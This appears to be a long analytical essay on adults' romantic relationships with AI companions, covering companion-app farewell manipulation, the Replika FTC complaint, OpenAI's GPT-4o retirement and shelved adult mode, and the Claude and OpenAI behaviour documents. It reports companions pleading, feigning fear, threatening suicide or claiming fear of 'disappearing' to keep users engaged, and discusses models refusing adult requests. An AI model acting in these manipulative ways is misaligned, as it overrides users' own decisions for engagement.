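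Knox and colleagues present these links as hypotheses to test. The farewell experiments support one of them, that needy messages prolong conversations. The woman who renamed her boyfriend illustrates another, because she changed how she spoke about a human relationship to keep an AI calm. That such episodes lead to serious isolation is still a guess. But this account does explain how a general assistant could come to act needy without anyone planning it, since it may have learned the behavior from fiction.

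Their account, like the test of reflective endorsement, distinguishes what someone wants now from what they want to want. Their example is giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit.

Under one demanding definition of harm, a companion app harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By this standard, an app can relieve a man's loneliness and still harm him, if a better app would have done so without making him feel guilty about going to bed. That is a good reason to ask for the better app, but not to deny him companion apps altogether.

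The benefits they list include emotional support, practice for difficult conversations, and help for people who can't easily get mental health care. They also mention ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older adults with daily activities and puts them in touch with relatives. Not all of this evidence concerns romantic partners, but few of the benefits depend on the AI acting needy.

### The US complaint against Replika

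In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Replika's owner, Luka. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises the groups' allegations that Luka's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and used testimonials from people who didn't exist. The groups also say Replika's humanlike design leads users into unhealthy attachments.

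Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that the complaint accuses Replika of sending users a blurred "romantic" image that brings up an offer to buy the premium version when tapped. Its companions also allegedly suggest upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

These are still allegations by groups that campaign for regulation, and there appears to be no public sign that the FTC has acted on them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered several companies to provide information about companion chatbots, but for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. Its stated concern was children. Luka is not among the companies named in ABC7 Los Angeles' *FTC investigating AI 'companion' chatbots amid growing concern about harm to kids*.

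If the allegations are true, the two practices affect an adult's choice at different times. A false claim about therapy leaves users less informed when they decide to sign up. An offer made during an intimate conversation reaches them when they are least likely to think about the price. One can object to both practices without deciding whether adults should have AI partners.

### Does pressure weaken consent?

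Manipulation makes a choice less voluntary. Suppose an adult tells their AI companion that they are going to bed. It replies that it will be frightened without them, and they stay for another hour because they feel they must. The company's product has reversed their decision by claiming a fear that nobody has good reason to think it feels.

A rule against such replies would restrict the company and leave the adult free to talk for as long as they like. It would protect the adult's own decision about when to stop, so it isn't hard paternalism. It may not be paternalism at all on Dworkin's definition, because it doesn't clearly interfere with the adult's liberty. Someone who thinks adults should be free to have AI partners has a particular reason to support the rule, since that freedom includes being able to leave.

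The argument has limits, since a reply that delays someone by 30 seconds hardly makes them a captive, and a person who stays too long on some evenings may still have chosen the relationship. But if a companion has begged someone to stay every night for a year, "I want to keep him" is weaker evidence of what that person wants. The sensible response is to stop the companion from begging and then ask the person again.

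As Chow reports, Andrew Ferguson argued in a statement on targeted advertising that regulators shouldn't create categories of "permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was then an FTC commissioner and became the agency's chairman in 2025. A rule for companion apps could avoid creating such categories by forbidding a company to have its companions threaten suicide or claim to suffer when a user leaves, regardless of how the user feels about it.

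### Human partners plead too

People also say "don't go yet", sulk and make each other feel guilty. We don't usually think a wife stays with her husband involuntarily because he asked her to, and even Mill allowed pleading. If adults can cope with this from people, shielding them from it in a chatbot may seem condescending.

Part of the answer is that a human plea usually conveys information. If a husband says he will be lonely tonight, he probably will be, and his wife can weigh that against her wish to go out. When Jessie said it existed solely for the user, there was no loneliness to weigh. A companion app's plea also serves a business that, like Mill's alcohol dealers, may profit from excess. The app acts as both spouse and salesperson, and people accept more pressure from a spouse.

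This answer works better against some tactics than others. Feigned suffering and threats are false or coercive. A hint that the companion has one more thing to say needn't be either, since it may be true, and television series use cliffhangers without anyone questioning the audience's consent. The tactic that kept people longest is therefore one of the hardest to condemn. An occasional hint seems harmless, but a company would have a weaker defence if it used one at every goodbye because its data showed that people stayed.

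An adult might also ask for a possessive partner. Knox and colleagues found a Character.AI character called "possessive boyfriend", for example. Someone who chooses such a character consents to jealousy as part of the story, but they should still be able to step out of the story at any time. The app can allow this and still portray the character convincingly.

### Refusing the role or changing the design

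Manipulation is a reason to refuse the role only if a company can't provide the role without it. Flourish had no recorded manipulative replies, which shows that a companion can let people leave, though it was a wellness companion rather than a lover. The romantic apps offer some evidence too. Even on PolyBuzz, about four in ten replies weren't manipulative. One young woman's Replika partner told her it might be good for her to go out and meet people, though it added that it would always be there.

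Refusal can also fail in practice, hurting the user without preventing the relationship. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose AI, on the general assistant DeepSeek, gently turned her down and told her to love someone in the real world. She found this painful and kept declaring her love for three or four days, until it agreed.

A companion could stay in its role without pressuring the user. When the user says goodnight, it would say goodnight warmly, without a question, a cliffhanger or a complaint. It would not claim to suffer in the user's absence, and it would speak well of their friends. It would let the user set the pace of intimacy and drop a sexual topic as soon as they asked. The company would send only the notifications the user had chosen, and would never sell upgrades during an argument or a love scene. In any story, however dark, a plain phrase chosen by the user would end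 the scene. If the user wanted to break up, the companion would accept it.

Knox and colleagues recommend much of this. Their suggested reply to a user who is going out with friends is "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." The first sentence is fine, but the second is a promise the company may not keep. They also suggest giving companions natural endings, like those of some Tamagotchi virtual pets, which grow up and move away. An adult who wants a partner for years might reasonably object to one that leaves on the designer's schedule, so such an ending should be the user's choice.

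Some users would miss the pressure to stay. One woman told her AI boyfriend that she was going to bed because she was angry with him, and was more upset when he replied "Goodnight". She had wanted him to come after her. Some overuse would also continue even if apps let people leave freely. Another woman had to put her phone in a drawer while she studied, because her companion "always had something good to say". That is closer to being unable to put down a good novel than to being manipulated. Anyone who wants to refuse her the relationship for that reason needs evidence of harm, because the argument about consent no longer applies.

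A company can easily check its design by repeating the farewell test, sending 200 goodbyes and counting the replies that try to prevent them. Some companies may not want to, since the hint kept people talking without making them more inclined to quit the app. Competition could therefore reward companies that keep using the hint, which is a reason for a rule that applies to all of them. China's 2026 regulation already bans inducing dependence. If a company can't stop its companions from threatening suicide when users leave, it should stop offering the role to new users until it can. For existing users, it should remove the threats at once and keep as much as possible of the companion they know.

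## OpenAI's reversals over GPT-4o and adult mode, 2025–2026

OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some adults came to treat it as a partner, and many of them were attached to one model, GPT-4o. The company removed GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back within days and retired it in February 2026. In October 2025 it promised adults erotic conversations with ChatGPT, a feature known as adult mode, but it shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026.

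### GPT-4o leaves and returns

TechBriefly (2026) attributes the popularity of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, among some paying users to its warm conversational style. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with little warning, and people who had confided in the old model found the new one cold. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes a Reddit user who blamed OpenAI's changes for worse depression and a relapse into an eating disorder. Another called GPT-5 a "corporate beige zombie". *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a petition to keep GPT-4o collected almost 6,000 signatures.

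Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by Sunday 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4o would return. Only subscribers got it back, for $20 a month. OpenAI thus favoured customers who paid, whereas Luka, when it restored erotic role-play to Replika, favoured those who had joined while the feature was on offer. A new subscriber who had never spoken to GPT-4o could now use it, while someone who had talked to it every night on a free account could not. A fee may be a fair way to cover the cost of running an extra model, but withdrawal is worse than refusal because people have come to rely on the model, and whether they pay has little to do with how much they rely on it.

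### What Altman said about attachment

*instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces almost all of a post on X in which Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He called it a mistake to have suddenly removed models that users depended on "in their workflows", though that phrase poorly describes losing a confidant. He also said that OpenAI had been tracking this attachment closely for about a year. That makes the lack of notice harder to excuse, because the company had good reason to expect that some people would grieve.

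Altman thought most users could distinguish reality from fiction or role-play, but a small percentage could not. He did not want the AI to reinforce delusions in users who were mentally fragile and prone to them. He worried more about subtler cases, such as a user who feels better after every conversation but is unknowingly drifting away from their long-term well-being, "however they define it", or one who wants to use ChatGPT less but feels unable to. He wrote that treating adults like adults would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want".

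Pushing back on someone can be compatible with respecting their choice. Altman's standard is close to reflective endorsement because it relies on the user's own idea of a good life. If an adult has told ChatGPT that they want to see more of their friends, it can fairly ask whether talking to it until midnight is helping. Altman's post doesn't cover what should happen if the adult says that it is helping, or that they no longer want to see their friends more. The adult has made the decision only if ChatGPT then drops the subject, because if it keeps resisting, OpenAI is deciding for them.

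Altman was more relaxed about another OpenAI app. He wrote in a blog post that autumn that if users truly just wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", the app would help them do it, because OpenAI didn't want to be "paternalistic" about what counts as time well spent. The choice to spend an evening scrolling angrily seems to deserve no more deference than the choice to spend it with an AI husband, unless the AI relationship is more dangerous, which the trials on dependence haven't shown.

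An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's return were clearly written by GPT-4o. He was judging by their style, so he may have been wrong about some. Even if he was right, people who get help with a letter usually mean what it says. It would be more worrying if the model had given users the idea of protesting, but his posts contain no evidence of that.

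### Living with a partner the company can change

For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose AI assistants in the months after GPT-5's launch. Between October and December 2025, they interviewed 13 people, surveyed 43 and collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum whose members mostly have companions on ChatGPT.

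None of the 13 had been looking for a partner. They had started using a chatbot out of curiosity, or for help with job applications, work problems or stories. Several said the chatbot initiated the romance by suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband". Some chatbots said they were afraid of "disappearing", which often strengthened the bond.

In June 2025 Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour and policy, published an essay called *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". She thought giving it a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion". She also distinguished whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to the person talking to it. She didn't think science could settle the first question without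 clear tests. OpenAI has a good deal of control over how conscious a model seems, because it chooses which answers to reward in training.

If the people Lee and colleagues interviewed remember correctly, some chatbots did what Jang had hoped to prevent. Their recollections don't show how often this happens, and not all of these companions ran on ChatGPT. A long, affectionate conversation also gives a language model many cues to reply like a lover. Still, OpenAI can't easily claim that its users alone caused their attachment.

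A reader who signed as Starling replied to Jang that people in these relationships "aren't confused" about them and are "adults with agency". Starling wanted age checks for specific risks rather than limits on everyone. The reply addresses Jang's worry about confusion but not her worry about dependence. Jang had noted that people who are certain an AI isn't conscious can still become deeply attached to it.

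Lee and colleagues asked their survey respondents who influenced the relationship. Respondents put themselves first, then the companion, then the company that runs it, ahead of their online community and their friends and family. The gap between the companion's influence and the company's wasn't statistically significant, so the order of those two is uncertain. After GPT-5, respondents described their companions as "censored" or "lobotomized". Some people changed how they spoke, to avoid setting off the model's safety responses. Respondents generally saw the change in their companion as the company's doing.

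A woman whom Pang and colleagues interviewed in China's AI romance community had feared losing her AI partner because of the platform's rules. The AI told her that nothing could part them: "As you exist, so do I commit myself." She found this comforting, but the AI had no control over the rules, so it couldn't keep that promise.

Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed believed that the new guardrails existed to protect companies from liability. If they were right, the guardrails weren't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, even if they felt patronising. Users have no way of checking this, since a company may train a model to give the same reply whether it wants to avoid lawsuits or protect its users.

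The disruption rarely ended a relationship. People rewrote their instructions to the chatbot, kept documents recording what they had done together, and "ported" their companions to other companies' models. Several disliked the "frat-boy" manner of Grok, xAI's chatbot, but valued its looser guardrails. Lee and colleagues recruited mostly through communities for people with AI companions, so they would have missed many who gave up and left. Among those who kept their companions, stricter rules at one company were often a reason to move to another, sometimes one with fewer safeguards.

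One respondent was pleased that, with GPT-5, her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". On the forum as a whole, though, the language had been growing slightly more positive before the launch. Afterwards it grew steadily more negative and suggested that users felt less in control. The immediate drop was small, and OpenAI also tightened its guardrails in the same months, so the launch may not account for all of the later decline.

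Altman's division between most users and a fragile few describes these people poorly. About half of the 13 had a history of trauma, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD. Many saw this as a key reason the relationship suited them. One had feelings for her companion but no delusions about him. She said she knew he wasn't human and didn't love her back, and that she had no problem with this.

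### Fifteen days' notice

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, with settings such as a "Friendly" tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

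Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who had access to it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers and most users couldn't have chosen it.

Neither reason is paternalistic. OpenAI said in its announcement that losing GPT-4o would be "frustrating for some users" and didn't mention relationships. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the newer models had extra guardrails that discouraged the kind of bond GPT-4o's users had formed. One of those users wrote that any model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. A warmer tone setting wouldn't restore a partner if the new model was also more likely to redirect a declaration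 of love. OpenAI could therefore end some people's relationships without announcing a decision about whether adults may have them.

Fifteen days' notice was better than the almost none users got in August 2025, but less than OpenAI gave other customers. OpenAI says business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, about nine weeks after the announcement. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3, a model known more for its reasoning than its personality. Since OpenAI could give 90 days' notice for o3, it could have done the same for GPT-4o, which people were in love with.

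OpenAI left GPT-4o available to software developers, and some users tried to rebuild their companions that way on their own computers, which helped those with the technical skill to do it. During a live podcast recording with Altman a week before the retirement, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman didn't address the retirement directly, but he said relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more.

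### The promise to adults

OpenAI was already thinking about erotica in May 2024, when Jang said the company wanted people to have "maximum control" as long as they didn't break the law or violate other people's rights (Michigan Public, 2024). She ruled out sexual deepfakes and said OpenAI wasn't trying to create AI pornography. In February 2025 the company relaxed its written rules for models to allow erotica in some contexts, and described this as a move away from "AI paternalism".

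In September 2025, Altman (2025) explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* how OpenAI would balance these aims. ChatGPT wouldn't flirt much by default, but it should flirt with adults who asked, though not with teenagers even if they asked. He wanted to extend adults' freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". Mill would have agreed about other people's freedom, but "harm" is less clear because it could include harm to the adult who asks.

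In mid-October Altman announced on X that verified adults would be able to have erotica from December. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He said it would help users with their long-term goals "without being paternalistic" but would treat people in a mental-health crisis differently (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He compared the plan to society's rules for R-rated films (Fortune, 2025). The comparison suits erotica fairly well, since both sets of rules depend mainly on age. It tells us less about an AI partner, because a film ends after two hours and can't hold a personal conversation with the viewer.

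Respect for adults was probably not the only motive. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that the announcement might be a signal to users who missed GPT-4o that OpenAI had heard them. Altman had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. A company can have commercial reasons to agree to an adult's request as well as to refuse it, so agreeing doesn't prove that it respects the adult.

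### Telling adults from teenagers

OpenAI planned to estimate each user's age from how they used ChatGPT. Altman decided that when a user's age was uncertain, ChatGPT would treat them as under 18. This would keep more teenagers out of the adult version but give more adults the teenage one. In some cases or countries, OpenAI might also ask for identification, which Altman called a "privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making.

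The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age-prediction system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT every week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% of users, which may also include adults mistaken for teenagers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

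Cases in which the system mistakes adults for minors attract less attention than the reverse. *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely*, a news summary by Particle.news, mentions complaints from adults misclassified in this way, who could correct the mistake through an identity-checking company called Persona. Such mistakes became more serious in August 2026, when OpenAI launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI tries to enrol all young users automatically. According to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026), this version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. If the system mistook a 40-year-old woman for a teenager, her ChatGPT partner of two years could therefore stop expressing love for her, which for her would amount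 to the partner being withdrawn.

Elgan thinks the teenage version proves that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. That assumes that what harms a 14-year-old harms everyone, which people who want different rules for adults deny. He would have a stronger argument if he asked OpenAI to let adults choose the restrictions for themselves, so that those who want a helpful assistant without declarations of affection don't have to pass as teenagers to get one.

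OpenAI could avoid most age-prediction errors in adult mode by requiring identification from anyone who wanted to turn it on. People who didn't want erotica wouldn't need to identify themselves. Those who wanted it would have to link their legal names to their sexual conversations, and some would understandably decline, but the choice would be theirs. Protecting minors is a strong reason for a strict age check, but it justifies refusing all adults only if no check works well enough.

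### Who objected, and why

OpenAI missed its December launch date for adult mode, then missed its revised target of the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed its advisory council on well-being. The members unanimously opposed the plan, though OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead. They argued that AI erotica could encourage emotional dependence and that minors would get access to it. One adviser, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

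Employees worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users giving up real relationships. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Around this time OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who had led its product policy and had raised concerns about adult mode. According to TechRadar, the company says her dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave.

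In early March a spokesperson said that OpenAI was delaying adult mode to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", but that it still believed in treating adults like adults, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports. On 26 March news broke that OpenAI had put the plan on hold with no new date. Investors had questioned why it would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. That same week it closed Sora, its video app, as part of a retreat from what executives considered side projects, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report.

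| Reason for holding adult mode back | Who gave it | Paternalistic towards adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults may become dependent, use it compulsively or give up human relationships | Advisers and staff | Yes |
| Teenagers may get access | Advisers and outside critics | No |
| The model may produce illegal material | Engineers and other staff | No |
| OpenAI's reputation may suffer for little profit | Investors | No |
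| Other features matter to more users | OpenAI | No |
| Long-term research should come first | OpenAI | Partly |

OpenAI had several reasons for its decision, so the decision probably doesn't count as paternalism under Dworkin's definition, which requires the person's own good to be the only reason. The first objection in the table is still paternalistic. It is hard paternalism, because the advisers opposed launching the feature for any adult, including one who understood the risk and wanted it anyway. They may have thought that dependence would gradually make users' choices less voluntary. That concern would support warnings, regular questions and an easy way to turn the feature off.

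The "sexy suicide coach" remark also seems to be about the wrong feature. If the danger lies in an intense bond, people were already forming such bonds with ChatGPT without erotica, and they could continue after OpenAI shelved adult mode. It is reasonable to fear that erotica might intensify the bond, but nobody had tested this, which is presumably why OpenAI wanted research.

Feinberg's soft paternalism allows a temporary delay to find out whether a particular person's choice is voluntary. OpenAI's wait for research resembles this, but a study of average effects can't establish whether a particular adult knows what they are doing, and a delay with no end date amounts to refusing that adult. OpenAI could run a trial with verified adults who want the feature, which would produce the evidence it says it lacks.

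Adult mode appears to have stayed shelved. In early September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* that it still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. A month later the charity Common Sense Media tested the new version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that its guardrails weren't working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The finding makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it can give adults more freedom without exposing children.

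### Erotica without a partner, and the reverse

Adult mode would have given adults who want an AI partner only part of what they asked for. ChatGPT could write an explicit story for a user who feels no attachment to the chatbot, or play a devoted husband for years without any sexual exchange. Explicit stories carry the risk that the content is illegal or that minors see it. A long-term relationship is more likely to lead to dependence, and to grief when OpenAI retires a model.

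Jang's two statements show that someone can consistently treat erotica and romance differently. In 2024 she was open to erotica for people who asked for it, and in 2025 she didn't want ChatGPT to present itself as having romantic interests. Her essay was about the default personality, so it doesn't settle what ChatGPT should do when an adult asks it to act as if it were in love. Business Today (2026) reported that employees and investors raised concerns about adult mode, including unhealthy emotional dependence, which applies at least as strongly to a nonsexual AI romance as to a sexual chatbot.

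xAI joined the two together. In July 2025 it gave Grok's subscribers Ani, an animated character whom MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes as a possessive goth girlfriend. Users had to reach a certain relationship level before her sexual mode became available, Social Media Today reports, and IBTimes UK says that she appeared in lingerie at level three and that users as young as 12 could reach her. Euronews (2025) reports that xAI also planned a male companion and advertised for an engineer to work on "waifus", fictional characters whom fans treat as romantic partners.

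Adults who wanted only erotica from Ani had to build a relationship with it first, and those who wanted a relationship got a partner whose intimacy worked like a reward in a game. One can defend adults' right to both and still object to combining them this way, because it uses sex to make people spend longer with the app. The approach seems to have helped xAI's business, as Storyboard18 reports that Grok's downloads and in-app spending rose sharply after the company introduced Ani and other sexual features.

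In October 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said at a conference that Microsoft wouldn't provide simulated erotica but other companies would. That decision does little to limit adults' choices while Grok and the companion apps are available. Suleyman has also argued that companies shouldn't build AI that seems conscious, which counts against an AI partner that says it missed the user, even if they never talk about sex.

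To respond to adults who want a partner, OpenAI would have to decide whether ChatGPT may say "I love you" when asked, whether it may keep saying it for years, and how much notice users will get before a new model stops saying it.

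## What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

When an adult asks a general assistant to be their partner, its answer depends largely on how it was trained. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Both documents warn against paternalism, but both companies train their models to avoid some of the relationships adults ask for.

### Autonomy and well-being in Claude's constitution

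Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to train Claude, and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The constitution mostly gives Claude considerations to weigh, with few fixed rules.

Anthropic says Claude should respect a user's autonomy, meaning their right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. Claude should also consider the user's well-being, giving weight to their long-term flourishing as well as to what they want now, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If the programmer says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it.

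A request for Claude to be someone's partner is harder to handle than a request to fix a bug, because people can dispute whether Claude's part in an adult's love life is within that adult's purview. Shiffrin's definition of paternalism raises the same question. Still, Askell and colleagues don't regard refusal as a safe choice. They want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and they consider the risk of being too cautious as real as the risk of causing harm.

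Anthropic also explains why it distrusts rigid rules about emotional conversations. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone talked about their feelings, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way elsewhere. Training Claude to brush off every declaration of love could similarly make it distant with lonely people in general, including those who only want to talk about a bad day.

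Businesses that build products on Claude get more say than the people who use those products. A business can give Claude a persona, within Anthropic's policies. It can also tell Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even when users ask. Askell and colleagues think Claude should comply, because the business plausibly has a legitimate reason and the potential for harm is low.

Claude should also be more cautious about requests to unlock unusual behaviour than about requests to be more careful. It should therefore agree more readily when an adult asks it to stop flirting than when one asks it to start.

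### Reliance the user would endorse

Askell and colleagues say Claude may encourage only the kinds of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally, but it should show that it cares about them having other good sources of support. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

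An adult who talks to Claude every night could pass this test. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to act differently when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest, and people don't always endorse what is in their interest. A widower might know all the facts, think them over and still approve of talking to Claude every evening, even if a psychologist would call the habit bad for him. If Claude overrides him for his own good, that is hard paternalism. If it goes by what he would endorse, it should ask him and believe his answer. The constitution leans towards asking, since it warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

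### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), is a public rulebook that relies more on ranked instructions. In the October version, the highest-ranked rules mostly prohibit things like catastrophic harm and lawbreaking, and no user can override them. The lowest-ranked are guidelines, which a user can override without mentioning them. For example, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it can drop its usual guideline against swearing. OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

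What an adult can get by asking therefore depends on how OpenAI ranks each rule. An adult can get endearments on request if OpenAI treats them as a matter of style, but no request will stop the model from discouraging attachment if OpenAI treats that as a safety boundary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. It would be odd for ChatGPT to grant that request but refuse an adult who asks to be called "darling".

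OpenAI also promises to train its models to benefit users, not to raise revenue or keep people on the site when that doesn't help them. If it keeps that promise, ChatGPT shouldn't plead with users to stay, the way some companion apps do.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This definition combines autonomy as a right to choose with autonomy as an ability, and the two can conflict when someone wants an AI partner.

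OpenAI's definition of care includes following relevant social norms. That makes sense for an assistant that sends emails on a user's behalf, but social norms would be a poor reason to refuse someone an AI partner. Many people still find such relationships embarrassing, and Mill objected to public opinion, as well as the law, controlling private lives.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec warns that a model substitutes its own judgement for the user's when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, for instance before they send an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

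This is close to soft paternalism, and it deals with the main weakness of reflective endorsement. This approach would let ChatGPT ask an adult whether they have considered that OpenAI retires its models, but ChatGPT would then have to accept the answer. A request for a lifelong partner is a difficult case, though, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

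### Emotional reliance, romance and erotica

OpenAI's training on attachment is stricter than that passage suggests. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company classified emotional reliance as a safety risk and trained ChatGPT to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it. Clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond.

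OpenAI made the change on 3 October 2025, as part of an update on conversations with people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and made responses that fell short of its desired behaviour 65–80% less common. Lee and colleagues began interviewing people with AI partners that month, so the interviewees' complaints about new guardrails probably reflected a real change.

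The 65–80% figure measures replies OpenAI didn't want, not harm to users. A chatbot might tell a lonely man that he doesn't need his friends, or tell a contented woman that it loves her too. Whether both replies count as failures depends on how OpenAI and its clinicians defined an unwanted reply. "Exclusive" is a useful limit because it seems to allow for someone who also has friends or a spouse. But ChatGPT sees only the conversation, and a person with a full social life may have no reason to mention it.

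In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 and listed romantic or sexualised role-play, along with self-harm and disordered eating, among the higher-risk subjects that call for extra care. Adults evidently have more freedom to role-play romance. The training on exclusive attachment is unlikely to affect an adult who wants to act out one romantic scene, but it may well affect one who wants the same character every night for five years.

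OpenAI's written rules have allowed erotica in some contexts, but the company shelved ChatGPT's adult mode. A rule based on context probably suits a novelist better than someone who wants ChatGPT as a lover, because the novelist can point to a purpose outside the conversation.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had explained in March that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. Training probably covers a year of nightly affectionate conversation badly.

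### A romance with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measured how often adults have romantic conversations with Claude. It sorted about 4.5 million conversations using software that summarises chats while protecting users' privacy. In 2.9% of them, people sought things like personal advice, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

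Anthropic says the last figure reflects Claude's training "to actively discourage such interactions", so it is a poor measure of how many adults would want a romance with Claude if Claude were more willing. It may also miss some existing romances. The researchers removed conversations in which people were writing stories or fictional dialogue, and role-play in which the user sent fewer than four messages. If a woman who thinks of Claude as her boyfriend talks to it about her job, the software might reasonably classify the conversation as coaching. The researchers also counted conversations rather than people, so up to 4,500 romantic role-plays could come from thousands of people who each tried it once, or from a few hundred who came back repeatedly.

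The same study found that longer coaching and counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, even though the person hadn't come for that. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. People tended to sound slightly more positive by the end, but Anthropic didn't study whether the improvement lasted or whether anyone became dependent. Anthropic said it wanted to discourage emotional dependency without dictating precisely how people used Claude.

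In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) interviewed a woman identified as "Vera", who has a romance with Claude anyway. Vera is 44, lives in Massachusetts and is unemployed. She has an autoimmune disorder, her husband works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country. She first used AI for small things like counting the calories in her dogs' food. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said, "it just kind of happened." In November 2025 she and a customised Claude called Theodore, or Teddy, declared their love for each other.

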